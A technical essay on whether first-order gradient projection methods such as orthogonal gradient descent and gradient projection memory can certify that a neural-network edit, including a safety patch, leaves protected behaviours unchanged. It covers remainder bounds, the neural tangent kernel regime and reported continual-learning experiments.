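# How far local linear approximations can certify that a model edit preserves other behaviours

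## What a first-order guarantee about an edit says

A model edit is a change to a trained neural network's weights, intended to alter one behaviour without affecting the others. Developers edit models to correct a wrong fact, repair a fault, or stop a language model from helping with a dangerous request. An edit that removes an unsafe behaviour is called a safety patch. Retraining from scratch would often achieve the same result but cost far more. Editing is difficult because the same weights contribute to many behaviours, so an update that fixes one answer tends to change others.

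A common remedy is to use derivatives to find which directions of weight change would alter the outputs that should stay the same, and to remove those directions from the update before applying it. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) proposed a version for networks that learn several tasks in turn, in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*. Later methods apply the idea to the inputs of a single layer or to directions of high curvature.

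Chilkuri and Eliasmith (2022), in *Debugging using Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, made a small edit of this kind. They swapped the labels of the twos and threes in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and trained a network of about 20,000 weights on the altered data. It scored 78% on correctly labelled test images. They then trained it further on twos and threes with the right labels, removing from each update the part that would have changed the outputs on a few hundred images of other digits. Accuracy rose to 98%, the same as when the network is trained on clean data from the start. A simpler safeguard, penalising the weights for moving far from their old values, did not work.

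That is a measured result on one small network. The mathematics behind the method guarantees something narrower.

### The expansion and its remainder

The vector θ lists all the network's weights, and f(θ) lists the network's outputs on the protected inputs, which are the inputs where its behaviour should stay the same. For a classifier, the outputs on each input are usually scores, one per class. The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of f(θ) with respect to θ, with one row per output in f(θ) and one column per weight. Each row is the gradient of one output, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises that output fastest.

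If an edit changes the weights by Δ, the new outputs are

f(θ + Δ) = f(θ) + JΔ + remainder.

The term JΔ is the first-order, or linear, part of the change. The remainder is everything the linear approximation leaves out.

The rows of J span a set of directions called the gradient subspace. Projection, in the sense used here, means removing from a proposed update g the component that lies in this subspace. When the rows are independent of one another, the projected update is

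Δ = g − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹Jg.

Multiplying by J gives JΔ = Jg − Jg = 0, so the first-order change on every protected input is exactly zero, whatever the size of the update. Each independent protected output removes one dimension from the space of allowed updates. A network with many more weights than protected outputs therefore still has many allowed directions, though these may not include the one needed for the edit.

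Some methods build the subspace from gradients of the loss (the training error) on the protected inputs instead of gradients of the outputs. This can lose information because, as Farajtabar and colleagues point out, the loss gradient is close to zero on an example that the network already fits well, even though the network's outputs there may be quite sensitive to the weights.

Projection does nothing about the remainder. To bound it, one needs to know how fast the Jacobian changes as the weights move. The Jacobian is β-Lipschitz near θ if moving the weights by a distance d changes it by at most β·d. Under that condition,

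size of remainder ≤ (β/2)·‖Δ‖²,

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update. Drusvyatskiy and Paquette (2016), in *Efficiency of minimizing compositions of convex functions and smooth maps*, prove this in three lines. The true change in output is the sum of many tiny changes along the straight path from θ to θ + Δ. A fraction t of the way along, the Jacobian differs from its starting value by at most βt‖Δ‖, so the linear approximation goes wrong there at a rate of at most βt‖Δ‖². Adding this up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the factor of one half.

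So halving the update cuts the worst-case error to a quarter. If the protected outputs may change by at most ε, the projected step can be any length up to √(2ε/β). A limit on output changes can also guarantee that a classifier's behaviour is preserved, because the label stays the same if the winning class leads by a margin m and every score moves by less than m/2.

The curvature bound β must hold along the whole path, and measuring the curvature at θ alone does not establish that. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through) have kinks where the Jacobian jumps, and no finite β covers a step that crosses one. For smooth networks, a finite β exists on any bounded region, but worst-case estimates tend to grow quickly with depth, and a very large β permits only a very small step.

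### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example has two weights, a and b, and one protected output, their product f = a·b. At a = b = 1, the output is 1 and its gradient is (1, 1). Suppose the edit is meant to increase a, so the proposed update is (1, 0). Removing the update's component along the gradient leaves (0.5, −0.5), which is 0.5 times the orthogonal vector (1, −1).

To first order this step leaves the product unchanged, but the weights become 1.5 and 0.5, and the product falls to 0.75. Here β equals 1 and ‖Δ‖² equals 0.5, so the bound allows an error of 0.25, which is exactly the error that occurs. Projection still helped, because raising a by the same 0.5 and leaving b alone would have moved the product to 1.5, an error twice as large.

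Splitting the edit into ten smaller steps, and recomputing the gradient before each one, reduces the loss. At weights (a, b) the gradient of the product is (b, a), so the orthogonal direction is (a, −b). A step of relative size 0.05 multiplies a by 1.05 and b by 0.95. After ten steps the product is (1.05 × 0.95)¹⁰, or about 0.975. The protected output has fallen by about 2.5% instead of 25%, even though a has increased more than it did in the single-step edit.

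| Edit | Final a and b | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a by 0.5, no projection | 1.5 and 1 | 1.5 |
| One projected step of 0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ten steps of 0.05, first direction kept throughout | 1.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ten steps of relative size 0.05, direction recomputed | 1.63 and 0.60 | 0.975 |

The third row matters most in practice. Ten small steps along the original direction (1, −1) end in the same place as one large step and do the same damage. If an editor computes the protected subspace once and keeps using it after the weights have moved, every step is orthogonal to the same stored gradients. The sum of the steps is too, so the whole run counts as a single step, and the bound depends on the total distance travelled, however small the steps are. If the editor recomputes the subspace before each step, the errors add up step by step, and n equal steps covering a total length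 L have a combined error of at most βL²/(2n), a bound that shrinks as n grows.

Edits often rely on stale subspaces, built from gradients computed at earlier weights. Farajtabar and colleagues assume that the data from earlier tasks are no longer available, so they store the old gradients and use them in place of the current ones, arguing that the two stay close near the old weights. Chilkuri and Eliasmith also computed their gradients once, before the edit began. An editor who still has the protected inputs can recompute the subspace, but each recomputation requires new gradients for all of those inputs.

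### When the linear picture lasts

In some networks, the Jacobian hardly changes over a whole training run. Researchers usually study this with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the matrix JJᵀ from the projection formula. Each entry is the inner product of the output gradients of two inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains that when an entry is large, a training step that changes the prediction on one input tends to change the prediction on the other. The example above has only one output, so the kernel is a single number, a² + b². It starts at 2 and reaches 2.5 after the large step.

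*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) shows that the kernel is constant for all values of the weights if and only if the model is linear in its weights. In that case the remainder is zero, the gradient subspace does not change, and projection protects the chosen outputs exactly at any step size. The paper also shows that if the second derivatives of the output stay below a small number throughout a region of weight space, the kernel changes only slightly within that region. Large second derivatives, which also determine β, can therefore cause both kernel drift and a large remainder. An editor can monitor the kernel for signs that the linear approximation is failing, but even if it is steady at a few points, it may change between them.

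Training in which the NTK barely changes is said to be in the kernel regime. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call it lazy training. Any smooth network follows its linear approximation for the first few moments of training. Training is lazy when the two stay close until it stops, so that the loss falls a long way while the Jacobian hardly moves. For a squared-error loss they give a sufficient condition:

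(distance of the outputs from their targets) × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the Jacobian)² must be much less than 1.

Because of the first factor, an edit that requires a small change in a network's output can stay in the kernel regime when one that requires a large change cannot. Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020), in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent*, prove that projection prevents forgetting in this regime.

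The alternative is feature learning, in which the network's internal representations (the values its hidden layers compute for each input) change substantially during training, and the NTK changes with them. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, note that networks in practice often operate far from the kernel limit, and that an adapting kernel can let a network learn from much less data when the original kernel suits the task poorly. The same adaptation makes it harder to protect other behaviours. However, the regime describes a particular stretch of training, so a model that learned its features during a long initial training may still respond almost linearly to a short edit afterwards, though this has to be tested.

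### Three questions for any protected edit

Anyone relying on projection to keep a behaviour intact has to ask three things.

The size of the remainder depends on the length of the update and on the curvature along its path. A low learning rate helps keep the remainder small for a single step, but a thousand such steps can add up to a long update.

The subspace stays valid as the weights move if the Jacobian is nearly constant or the editor recomputes the subspace often enough. Otherwise, the later steps are orthogonal to outdated gradients.

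Choosing step sizes carefully does not show whether the protected inputs represent the behaviour one cares about. In the two-weight example, suppose the network had a second, unprotected output equal to a/b. Over the ten steps, this output rises from 1 to about 2.7, while the product stays within 2.5% of its starting value. A real behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests covers an unlimited number of inputs, and an editor protects only a sample of them. The editor hopes that the gradients for the other inputs lie mostly within the same subspace. The Taylor expansion gives no reason to expect this, so the evidence must come from elsewhere.

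### Certificates and test scores

A certificate is a proved bound on how much behaviour can change, with its assumptions checked for the model at hand. A good test score is weaker because it covers only the inputs tested and the quantity measured. Chilkuri and Eliasmith ran a second experiment that shows how much the choice of measure matters. They used projected random updates to make the faulty network forget its swapped labels, and stopped when its accuracy on the mislabelled digits was no better than chance. By that measure, the fault was gone, but the network's average confidence on those images had only dropped from 0.98 to 0.78, compared with about 0.12 for a network with random weights.

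In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) certify claims of the form "for every input in this region, this output is at most zero" by proving that no counterexample exists. They also prove that no finite set of tests can replace such a certificate. For any finite set of test inputs, there is a network and an edit that passes every test even though the skill it was meant to remove survives in some region between the test points, and this region can be arbitrarily small. In their worked example, the edited network passed on a grid of 40,401 points and on 300 random inputs, but an automated solver then found the skill intact in a band 0.0006 wide between neighbouring grid points.

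They built that network to illustrate the point, but their search through small networks trained in the ordinary way also found three such cases, each with a surviving region smaller than about two millionths of the input space. A region that small matters more when someone is searching for it, as people who try to break safety measures do. The theorem covers only deterministic tests that use outputs alone, so a random sample can still support a statistical claim that failures are rare. Although the theorem is about removal, tests of preservation can fail in the same way, because a narrow spike between the test points can ruin a protected output without being detected.

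A certificate can also cover a region of weights. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a connected region around the current weights within which every setting provably meets a stated requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. Any update that stays inside the region meets the requirement, whatever data or training method produced it, and an update that leaves the region can be moved back in. Projecting out a gradient subspace, by contrast, restricts an update's direction but not its length. When the requirement concerns a whole distribution of inputs, they have to estimate it from a finite sample, so the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

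The bound (β/2)·‖Δ‖² can also serve as a certificate if someone has proved a value of β for the actual network along the path of the edit. It then covers only the protected inputs. Without a proved β, it is still sensible to choose an update that satisfies JΔ = 0, but the evidence that the update did no harm still comes from test scores.

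## Orthogonal gradient descent: the proof of no forgetting and its conditions

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) turns the projection formula into a training method. Farajtabar and colleagues designed it for continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks in turn without revisiting earlier data. Ordinary training in this setting causes catastrophic forgetting, a steep drop in accuracy on old tasks as the network learns new ones. A model edit is a two-task version of this problem, in which the first task is everything the model already does and the second is the correction. Bennani and colleagues' proof that OGD forgets nothing in the kernel regime takes a few lines, and most of the difficulty lies in its conditions.

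### The algorithm

OGD trains the network on the first task as usual, then computes gradients of the network's outputs on examples from that task. A ten-class classifier has ten output scores per example, so protecting all of them would take ten gradients per example. Farajtabar and colleagues store only the gradient of the correct class's score. In their tests, this worked about as well as using the same storage for gradients of all the scores, and better than storing the gradient of the average score.

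The stored gradients usually aren't perpendicular to one another, so OGD uses the Gram–Schmidt procedure to convert them into a set of mutually perpendicular directions. The procedure takes the gradients one at a time and subtracts from each whatever lies along the directions already in the set. Without this step, the projected update could still change the outputs OGD is meant to preserve. Suppose the stored gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and the proposed update is (0, 1, 1). Subtracting the update's component along each stored gradient separately leaves (−0.5, 0.5, 1), which still changes the first output. Gram–Schmidt gives the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and subtracting the components along those leaves (0, 0, 1), which changes neither output to first order.

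At each step of the second task, OGD computes the loss gradient g, subtracts its components along the stored directions to get g̃, and moves the weights by −ηg̃, where η is the learning rate. When the task ends, OGD adds gradients from that task's examples to the stored set. A small enough projected step still reduces the new task's loss, because the inner product of −g̃ and g is −‖g̃‖². However, if g lies entirely in the span of the stored directions, g̃ is zero and the network cannot learn.

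Farajtabar and colleagues tried this on MNIST digits with a network of about 90,000 weights, storing 200 gradients per task. In one experiment, the pixels were scrambled in a different fixed way for each of five tasks. After training on the fifth task, accuracy on the first was 79.5% with OGD and 60.6% with ordinary training, compared with 93.2% for a network trained on all the tasks together. OGD scored much higher when each task was to distinguish a different pair of digits. Its final accuracy on the first task was then 98.6%, compared with 88.2% for ordinary training.

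### The theorem and its proof

Bennani and colleagues analyse OGD on a linearised network, one whose outputs follow the first-order expansion around the initial weights w₀ exactly:

f(x; w) = f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀).

Let w_k be the weights at the end of task k, and f_k the function the network computes with those weights. The theorem is that if x is a training example from task k and its gradient is in memory, then f_τ(x) = f_k(x) for every later task τ.

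Since the model is linear in its weights, the change in its output on x is a sum with one term per later task:

f_τ(x) − f_k(x) = Σ ∇f(x; w₀)·(w_j − w_{j−1}), for j from k + 1 to τ.

Each difference w_j − w_{j−1} is the total of the steps that OGD took during task j. Each step was perpendicular to every gradient in memory, so their total is too. The vector ∇f(x; w₀) is one of the gradients in memory, so every term in the sum is zero. This argument holds for any size of weight change and any number of later tasks.

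In the paper's analysis, each new task adds a correction fitted to the earlier model's errors on the new data. The correction at an input x depends on the kernel between x and the new examples, which OGD computes from projected gradients. A stored example has a projected gradient of zero, so its kernel value with every new example is zero, and the correction there is also zero.

Bennani and colleagues use this to bound OGD's expected loss on fresh data from each earlier task. The corresponding bound for ordinary training has an extra term for forgetting. The OGD bound is a weaker guarantee than the one for stored examples, because predictions on individual unseen inputs may still change.

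### What the proof assumes

The proof uses the constant kernel both to remove the remainder of the linear approximation and to make the gradient stored at the end of task k equal to the gradient at all later weights. If the network's Jacobian changes, the remainder can be nonzero and the stored subspace may no longer match the span of the current gradients.

The theorem also requires what Bennani and colleagues call infinite memory, which in practice means storing a gradient for every training example from every earlier task. By linearity, the protection extends to any input whose gradient is an exact linear combination of the stored ones. But each linearly independent gradient removes one dimension in which the weights can move. Once the stored gradients span the whole weight space, the theorem still holds because the weights can't move at all, but the network can learn nothing more.

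The analysis covers the version of OGD that stores only the gradient of the correct class's score. With more than two classes, that score can stay unchanged while another class's score rises above it, so the predicted label can change even though the theorem holds. Guaranteeing the label with this method requires storing the gradient of every class's score.

Bennani and colleagues assume that the loss is the squared error plus a penalty on the distance from the previous task's weights, and that the learning rate is below a limit set by the kernel. They need these conditions to show that training converges and to derive the solution it reaches. The no-forgetting step of the proof works for any loss, because OGD projects every gradient to be perpendicular to the directions stored in memory.

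The loss still affects whether a real network stays close to its linearisation. For squared error, earlier work had shown that the kernel of a very wide network stays close to a fixed limit throughout training. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that under cross-entropy this fails at every finite width if training continues forever. Cross-entropy is the usual loss for classifiers and the one that Farajtabar and colleagues used. It keeps falling as the scores grow, so the weights would have to move without bound if the kernel stayed well behaved, and the proof derives a contradiction from that. The result concerns unlimited training time, so a short edit under cross-entropy may still stay in the kernel regime.

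The proof also assumes plain gradient steps. Adam, a common alternative, rescales the step for each weight separately, which can reintroduce a component in the protected subspace unless the projection is applied after the rescaling. Farajtabar and colleagues left the extension to Adam for later work.

### Forgetting in trained networks

Bennani and colleagues tested how well the theorem holds for ordinary networks. They compared OGD with a variant, OGD+, that keeps some of the old examples and recomputes their gradients at the end of every task. The new gradients replace the old ones and both methods store 100 per task, so they project away from the same number of directions. In the table, forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from a task's best accuracy to its accuracy at the end of the sequence.

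| Benchmark | Trained network | Weights per training example | Forgetting, OGD | Forgetting, OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST with scrambled pixels, 15 tasks | Two hidden layers of 100 units | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| MNIST with rotated digits, 15 tasks | The same | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs), 20 tasks | LeNet, a small convolutional network | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB-200 (photographs of birds), 10 tasks | Three-layer classifier on frozen AlexNet features | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

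Refreshing the gradients removed between a third and a half of the forgetting on the MNIST tasks, so stale gradients caused much of it. Refreshing made no difference on the other two benchmarks. Bennani and colleagues take this as a sign that the Jacobian hardly changed there, because those networks have many more weights per example.

Yet those networks still lost 13 and 21 points, so having a thousand weights per example was not enough to prevent forgetting. If their gradients were steady, most of that loss must come from violating the other conditions, because 100 gradients cannot represent a whole task and the rival classes' scores were free to change. Drift within a task could also contribute, since OGD+ refreshes its gradients only between tasks.

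Measuring accuracy only on the stored examples tests the theorem more closely, because its guarantee covers only those examples. On MNIST, the accuracy lost on them shrank as Bennani and colleagues widened the hidden layers from 100 to 400 units, and also as they increased the memory from 100 to 300 gradients per task. We would expect both trends from the theorem.

The damage from stale gradients was clearest on long task sequences. After 15 scrambled-pixel tasks, accuracy on the first task was 33.1% with OGD and 72.8% with OGD+. Another method, A-GEM, reached 76.0% even though it protects only one direction, the average loss gradient on a sample of old examples, which it recomputes at every step. Bennani and colleagues suggest that A-GEM did better than OGD because its gradient is fresher. But A-GEM also allows updates that improve the old tasks, which OGD does not, so the comparison between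 OGD and OGD+ is cleaner evidence of the damage from stale gradients.

### Storing only some of the gradients

Memory limited orthogonal gradient descent from the start, because the method forgets less when it stores more gradients. On rotated digits, Farajtabar and colleagues found that accuracy on the first task after training on the second was 76.4% with 20 stored gradients, 82.9% with 200 and 87.1% with 2,000. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) notes that the storage and the computation per update both grow with the number of gradients times the number of weights. For a network with a billion weights, 200 gradients at two bytes per number take up 400 gigabytes.

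The cost of leaving a gradient out is easy to calculate. Take an input x whose gradient is not in memory, and let r be the part of that gradient that lies outside the stored subspace. A projected edit Δ changes the output on x by r·Δ to first order. If the gradient at x changes no faster than β allows, then

change in the output on x ≤ ‖r‖·‖Δ‖ + (β/2)·‖Δ‖².

Halving the size of the edit halves the first term and quarters the second, so for small edits the gaps in memory matter more than the curvature. Stale gradients also contribute to r, which grows as the true gradient turns away from the stored one.

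Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*, worked out the equivalent for whole tasks, again for linearised networks. Their overlap matrix compares the main gradient directions of an old task with those of a new one, and its singular values are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. Ordinary training forgets most when these subspaces nearly coincide. If they barely overlap, projection adds little. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) proves that ordinary training in the kernel regime can forget arbitrarily little when the tasks' data lie in perpendicular directions and the noise is small.

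With projection, only the overlap outside the stored directions matters. Doan and colleagues therefore propose PCA-OGD, which stores the d directions that capture most of the variation among the old task's gradients, instead of d gradients picked at random. Let σ be the largest singular value left out of memory. For a single later task, they bound the summed squared change in the old outputs by σ² times factors for the remaining overlap and for how much the new task has to change. If nothing is left out, σ is zero and the bound reduces to Bennani's theorem. For several later tasks, they add up the bounds. This is not quite right, because the squared length of a sum of vectors can exceed the sum of their squared lengths. The total needs an extra factor equal to the number of later tasks.

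Their measurements show how much a limited memory misses.

| | Scrambled MNIST | Rotated MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient variance captured by 10 directions | 35% | 69% | 59% |
| By 100 directions | 62% | 86% | 79% |
| By 500 directions | 83% | 94% | 93% |
| Forgetting, ordinary training | 14.9 | 29.6 | 22.7 |
| Forgetting, OGD with a memory of 100 | 9.7 | 16.5 | 8.3 |
| Forgetting, PCA-OGD with a memory of 100 | 9.1 | 11.7 | 5.4 |

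Choosing the directions well helps when the old task's gradients share structure, as they do for rotated digits, but it hardly helps for scrambled pixels. Even 500 directions leave out between 6% and 17% of the variance. These percentages are averages over examples, so PCA-OGD could discard most of an unusual input's gradient.

Doan and colleagues also measured the kernel directly and found that it grew steadily over the MNIST sequences but hardly changed after the first CIFAR-100 task. This supports Bennani's reading of the OGD+ results. However, the low forgetting that Doan and colleagues found on CIFAR-100 does not test the theorem, because they left the convolutional layers unprotected. They projected the updates only in the fully connected layers because that worked better.

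### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

These results date from 2019 to 2021 and concern small image classifiers. More recent theory leaves the theorem standing and makes it sharper. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, considers a network with frozen features φ(x) and a trainable linear layer on top. If the network fits the old task perfectly under squared loss, then an update Δ raises the old loss by exactly

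½ ΔᵀΣΔ,

where Σ is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the old task's data. The old loss therefore stays the same if and only if Δ lies in the null space of Σ. Bennani's theorem shows that perpendicular updates are sufficient, and this shows that they are also necessary. It follows that some edits have an unavoidable cost. If the old and new tasks rely on the same feature direction and need different weights along it, no harmless update reaches the best solution for the new task.

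For networks whose features change during the update, Störk replaces Σ with the curvature of the old loss averaged along the update's path. The formula remains exact, but computing it requires knowing where the update ends, so it can measure forgetting but can't rule it out in advance. A simpler prediction holds the curvature fixed, but its correlation with actual forgetting fell to about 0.4 in deep networks.

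Störk also shows that, without assuming a constant kernel, the old loss stays exactly constant if the weights move continuously and always perpendicular to the current gradients. Real training takes finite steps, so recomputing the subspace can only approach this limit.

*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) revises the explanation of why projection works. It separates forgetting into first-order and second-order parts and finds that the first-order part is small, because the gradient of the old loss is nearly zero at the end of training. Most of the damage comes from the curvature of the old loss. The paper argues that projection helps because it also keeps updates out of the directions where that loss curves most.

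### The networks that the theorem covers

A single linear layer on top of frozen features is the clearest practical case of a model that is linear in its trained weights. Its linearity is clear from the architecture, so the theorem certifies that training preserves every output whose gradient is in memory, up to rounding error. The CUB-200 experiment came close to this case, but its classifier had three trainable layers on top of the frozen features.

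For very wide networks trained with squared loss, the theorem holds approximately, and a certificate would need a proved bound on the error at the network's actual width. For an ordinary network with several trainable layers, the theorem applies to the linearised copy but doesn't guarantee anything about the network itself. OGD can still work well on such networks. The digit classifier that Chilkuri and Eliasmith repaired had fewer weights than the standard MNIST training set has images, so a theorem about heavily overparameterised networks doesn't explain its recovery.

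## The same projection at small and large learning rates

Orthogonal gradient descent (OGD) relies on gradients from old weights, so it should fail once the weights have moved far enough. *Towards Guarantees for Parameter Isolation in Continual Learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tested this by running OGD and two other projection methods at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.00001. The others were gradient projection memory (GPM) and Hessian projection, which removes the directions in which the old tasks' losses curve most. All three forgot little at the lower rate. At the higher rate, GPM still forgot little, but OGD and Hessian projection forgot about as much as ordinary training.

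### The null-forgetting constraint

The Hessian H of an old task's loss is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights. The eigenvectors of H are directions in weight space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one of them. If training on the old task ended at a minimum, the gradient there is zero, and an update Δ raises the old loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. This expression has the same form as Störk's formula for frozen features, but here it is only a quadratic approximation.

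Suppose a network has learned t − 1 tasks and so far forgotten none of them. Lanzillotta and colleagues show that, within this approximation, the next update causes no forgetting if and only if

Δᵀ(H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₜ₋₁)Δ = 0.

They call this the null-forgetting constraint. At a minimum of the loss, the Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, so the terms can't cancel, and the update has to avoid every direction in which the loss on any earlier task curves. The result assumes that training on each task ends near a minimum and that the solutions to all the tasks lie close together in weight space. The second assumption may not hold at a high learning rate.

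Hessian projection enforces the constraint directly, using the leading eigenvectors of each old task's Hessian, while OGD satisfies it indirectly. Near a minimum, the Hessian is roughly the average of GAGᵀ over the old examples, where the columns of G are the gradients of an example's output scores and A holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those scores. If an update is perpendicular to every column of G for every old example, multiplying this average by the update gives zero. In the experiments, the similarity between this average and the true Hessian was about 0.7, where 1 is a perfect match.

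The matrix A also helps explain why Farajtabar and colleagues could store only the gradient of the correct class's score. If a confident classifier with K classes, trained with cross-entropy, spreads the leftover probability equally over the wrong classes, the diagonal entry of A for the correct class is about K − 1 times as large as the entry for any other class. With only two classes, the two entries are equal.

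### Forgetting at the two rates

The main experiment used five tasks, each with MNIST digits rotated by a different angle between −45° and 45°. The network had three hidden layers of 50 units and about 18,000 weights, few enough to compute the full Hessian. Each method stored enough directions to capture 99% of the spectral energy, which for the Hessian is the sum of squared eigenvalues.

According to the list of settings, every run used a learning rate of 0.01 for the first task, and only the later tasks used the lower rate. The runs with the lower rate therefore resemble a gentle edit to a normally trained model. Lanzillotta and colleagues write that they kept the number of epochs (passes through the data) fixed, but the same list gives 5 epochs at the higher rate and 15 at the lower.

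They plotted the forgetting of the three methods, and gave these figures for ordinary training, averaged over pairs of earlier and later tasks:

| Ordinary training | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the weights from the earlier task's solution | 8.19 | 1.23 |
| Rise in the earlier task's loss | 2.26 | 0.30 |
| Error in predicting that rise from the gradient and Hessian | 1.55 | 0.15 |

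With steps a thousand times smaller, the weights ended up only about seven times closer to the old solution. The quadratic prediction was off by two thirds of the actual value at the higher learning rate and by half at the lower one, so the theory describes even the lower-rate run only roughly.

At the lower learning rate, the actual updates violated the constraint by 0.27 for ordinary training, 0.004 for GPM and 0.0001 for OGD. OGD therefore did what its theory requires as long as the weights stayed close.

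In another test, they moved the weights away from a solution, either along the leading Hessian eigenvectors or in random directions. Close to the solution, the loss changed faster along the eigenvectors. Beyond a certain radius the difference vanished, which suggests that Hessian projection protects no better at that distance than removing random directions. The radius was larger for larger networks.

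Computing the full Hessian took too much computation for two of these larger networks, so the researchers projected out only the top 10 or 20 eigenvectors per task and trained at a low learning rate. On CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, projecting out 20 eigenvectors reduced average forgetting from 29 to 16 percentage points in a ResNet (a convolutional network) and from 25 to 11 in a vision transformer. But average accuracy on the task just learned fell from 51% to 42% in the ResNet and from 48% to 37% in the transformer.

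### Why GPM tolerates large steps

*Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) protects the inputs to each layer instead of the gradients of the network's outputs. A layer multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W and then applies a nonlinear function. The loss gradient for W is δxᵀ, where δ is the error signal from the later layers, so ordinary training changes W only along inputs the layer has received.

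After each task, GPM passes a sample of training examples through the network and records the inputs to every layer. A singular value decomposition finds the main directions of each layer's inputs, which become the columns of a matrix M. On later tasks, GPM replaces the layer's weight gradient G with G − GMMᵀ.

If a protected input x lies in the span of M, the total change ΔW to the layer satisfies ΔWx = 0, so (W + ΔW)x = Wx. The first layer receives the raw image, which doesn't depend on the weights, so its output on a protected image stays the same. The second layer then receives the same input and gives the same output, and so on up to the last layer.

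This argument doesn't use derivatives, so it holds for any step size, number of steps and curvature. The subspace also stays valid throughout training, because the inputs that define it don't change. OGD's subspace can become outdated, because output gradients also depend on the weights in later layers, which change during training.

Lanzillotta and colleagues give a more complicated guarantee for GPM. It assumes ReLU activations and a block-diagonal Hessian, meaning that second derivatives between weights in different layers are zero. They checked the second assumption and found that it did not hold. But their proof includes the layer-by-layer argument as an intermediate step, and that step is enough by itself, because fixing every layer's output also fixes the loss, whatever its Hessian. This explains why GPM could work when the block-diagonal assumption failed.

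The argument requires the projection to cover every weight that changes. Saha and colleagues used no bias terms, since changing a bias shifts a layer's output on all inputs, and they froze the batch-normalisation parameters (which rescale each layer's values) after the first task. When each task had its own final classifier, they left it unconstrained because later tasks didn't use it.

Exact protection also quickly uses up the directions in which a network's weights can still change. In the rotated-digit network, OGD removes at most 10 dimensions of weight space per protected image, one for each output score. GPM can remove 160, because it blocks the input direction for every unit in all four layers of weights. In a layer with 50 inputs, protecting 50 linearly independent examples this way leaves no allowed update to that layer.

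GPM therefore keeps only the main directions, typically enough to capture 95% or 99% of the inputs' squared length. Its subspace is incomplete, as are the approximate null spaces used to edit language models, and the guarantee becomes approximate. Let r be the part of a layer's original input that lies outside the protected subspace, and e the amount by which that input has shifted because of changes in earlier layers. For activation functions with a slope of at most one, such as ReLU, the shift passed to the next layer is at most

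‖W + ΔW‖·‖e‖ + ‖ΔW‖·‖r‖.

The shift is zero at the first layer, and it stays zero if r is zero everywhere. Unlike the bound for output-gradient projection, this bound needs no limit on second derivatives. For a stored input, an editor could rerun the network and measure the change, so the bound is more useful for a whole set of inputs with a known limit on r. It can be very loose in a deep network because the matrix norms multiply from layer to layer.

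Saha and colleagues found that raising the threshold reduced both the unwanted changes ΔWx and forgetting. On ten scrambled-pixel MNIST tasks, GPM's average accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 82.6% for OGD, and its accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 3 points, compared with 14 for OGD. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks, GPM's forgetting rounded to zero. After five dissimilar datasets, though, GPM already blocked updates in 78% of the gradient space.

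### Curvature, distance and the learning rate

For methods that do depend on staying close to the old weights, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, combine distance and curvature in one bound:

forgetting ≤ ½ · λ · ‖Δ‖²,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the first task's Hessian, also known as the sharpness. It resembles the remainder bound, but it limits the quadratic approximation to the loss, not the loss itself. It can't serve as a certificate unless someone also bounds the higher-order terms.

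Within the approximation, the bound is exact only when the update points along the sharpest direction. In a space with many dimensions, most directions are nearly perpendicular to that one, so the bound is usually loose. In Lanzillotta's two runs, the squared distance differed by a factor of about 44, but forgetting by a factor of less than 8.

According to Mirzadeh and colleagues, a high learning rate tends to lead training to flatter minima, which reduces λ, but also moves the weights further on the next task. They therefore suggest a high initial rate for the first task and lower rates afterwards. To separate the two effects, they trained each of two scrambled-pixel tasks in either a "stable" way, which favours flat minima through techniques such as dropout and learning-rate decay, or a "plastic" way, which does not.

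| First task | Second task | Forgetting of the first task |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 1.6 |
| Stable | Plastic | 4.8 |
| Plastic | Stable | 12.5 |
| Plastic | Plastic | 19.4 |

How the network learned the first task mattered more than how it learned the second. Someone editing a finished model cannot control how it was originally trained and can choose only the length and direction of the update.

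### Steps that are too large for the loss being trained

The learning rate η also has an upper limit that does not depend on the protected behaviours. Suppose the loss is quadratic and the weights are displaced by e from the minimum, along a direction with curvature λ. The gradient is λe, so one step changes the displacement to (1 − ηλ)e. Its size shrinks if ηλ is below 2 and grows if ηλ is above 2. Gradient descent is therefore stable only when η is less than 2/sharpness, where sharpness is the largest curvature in any direction.

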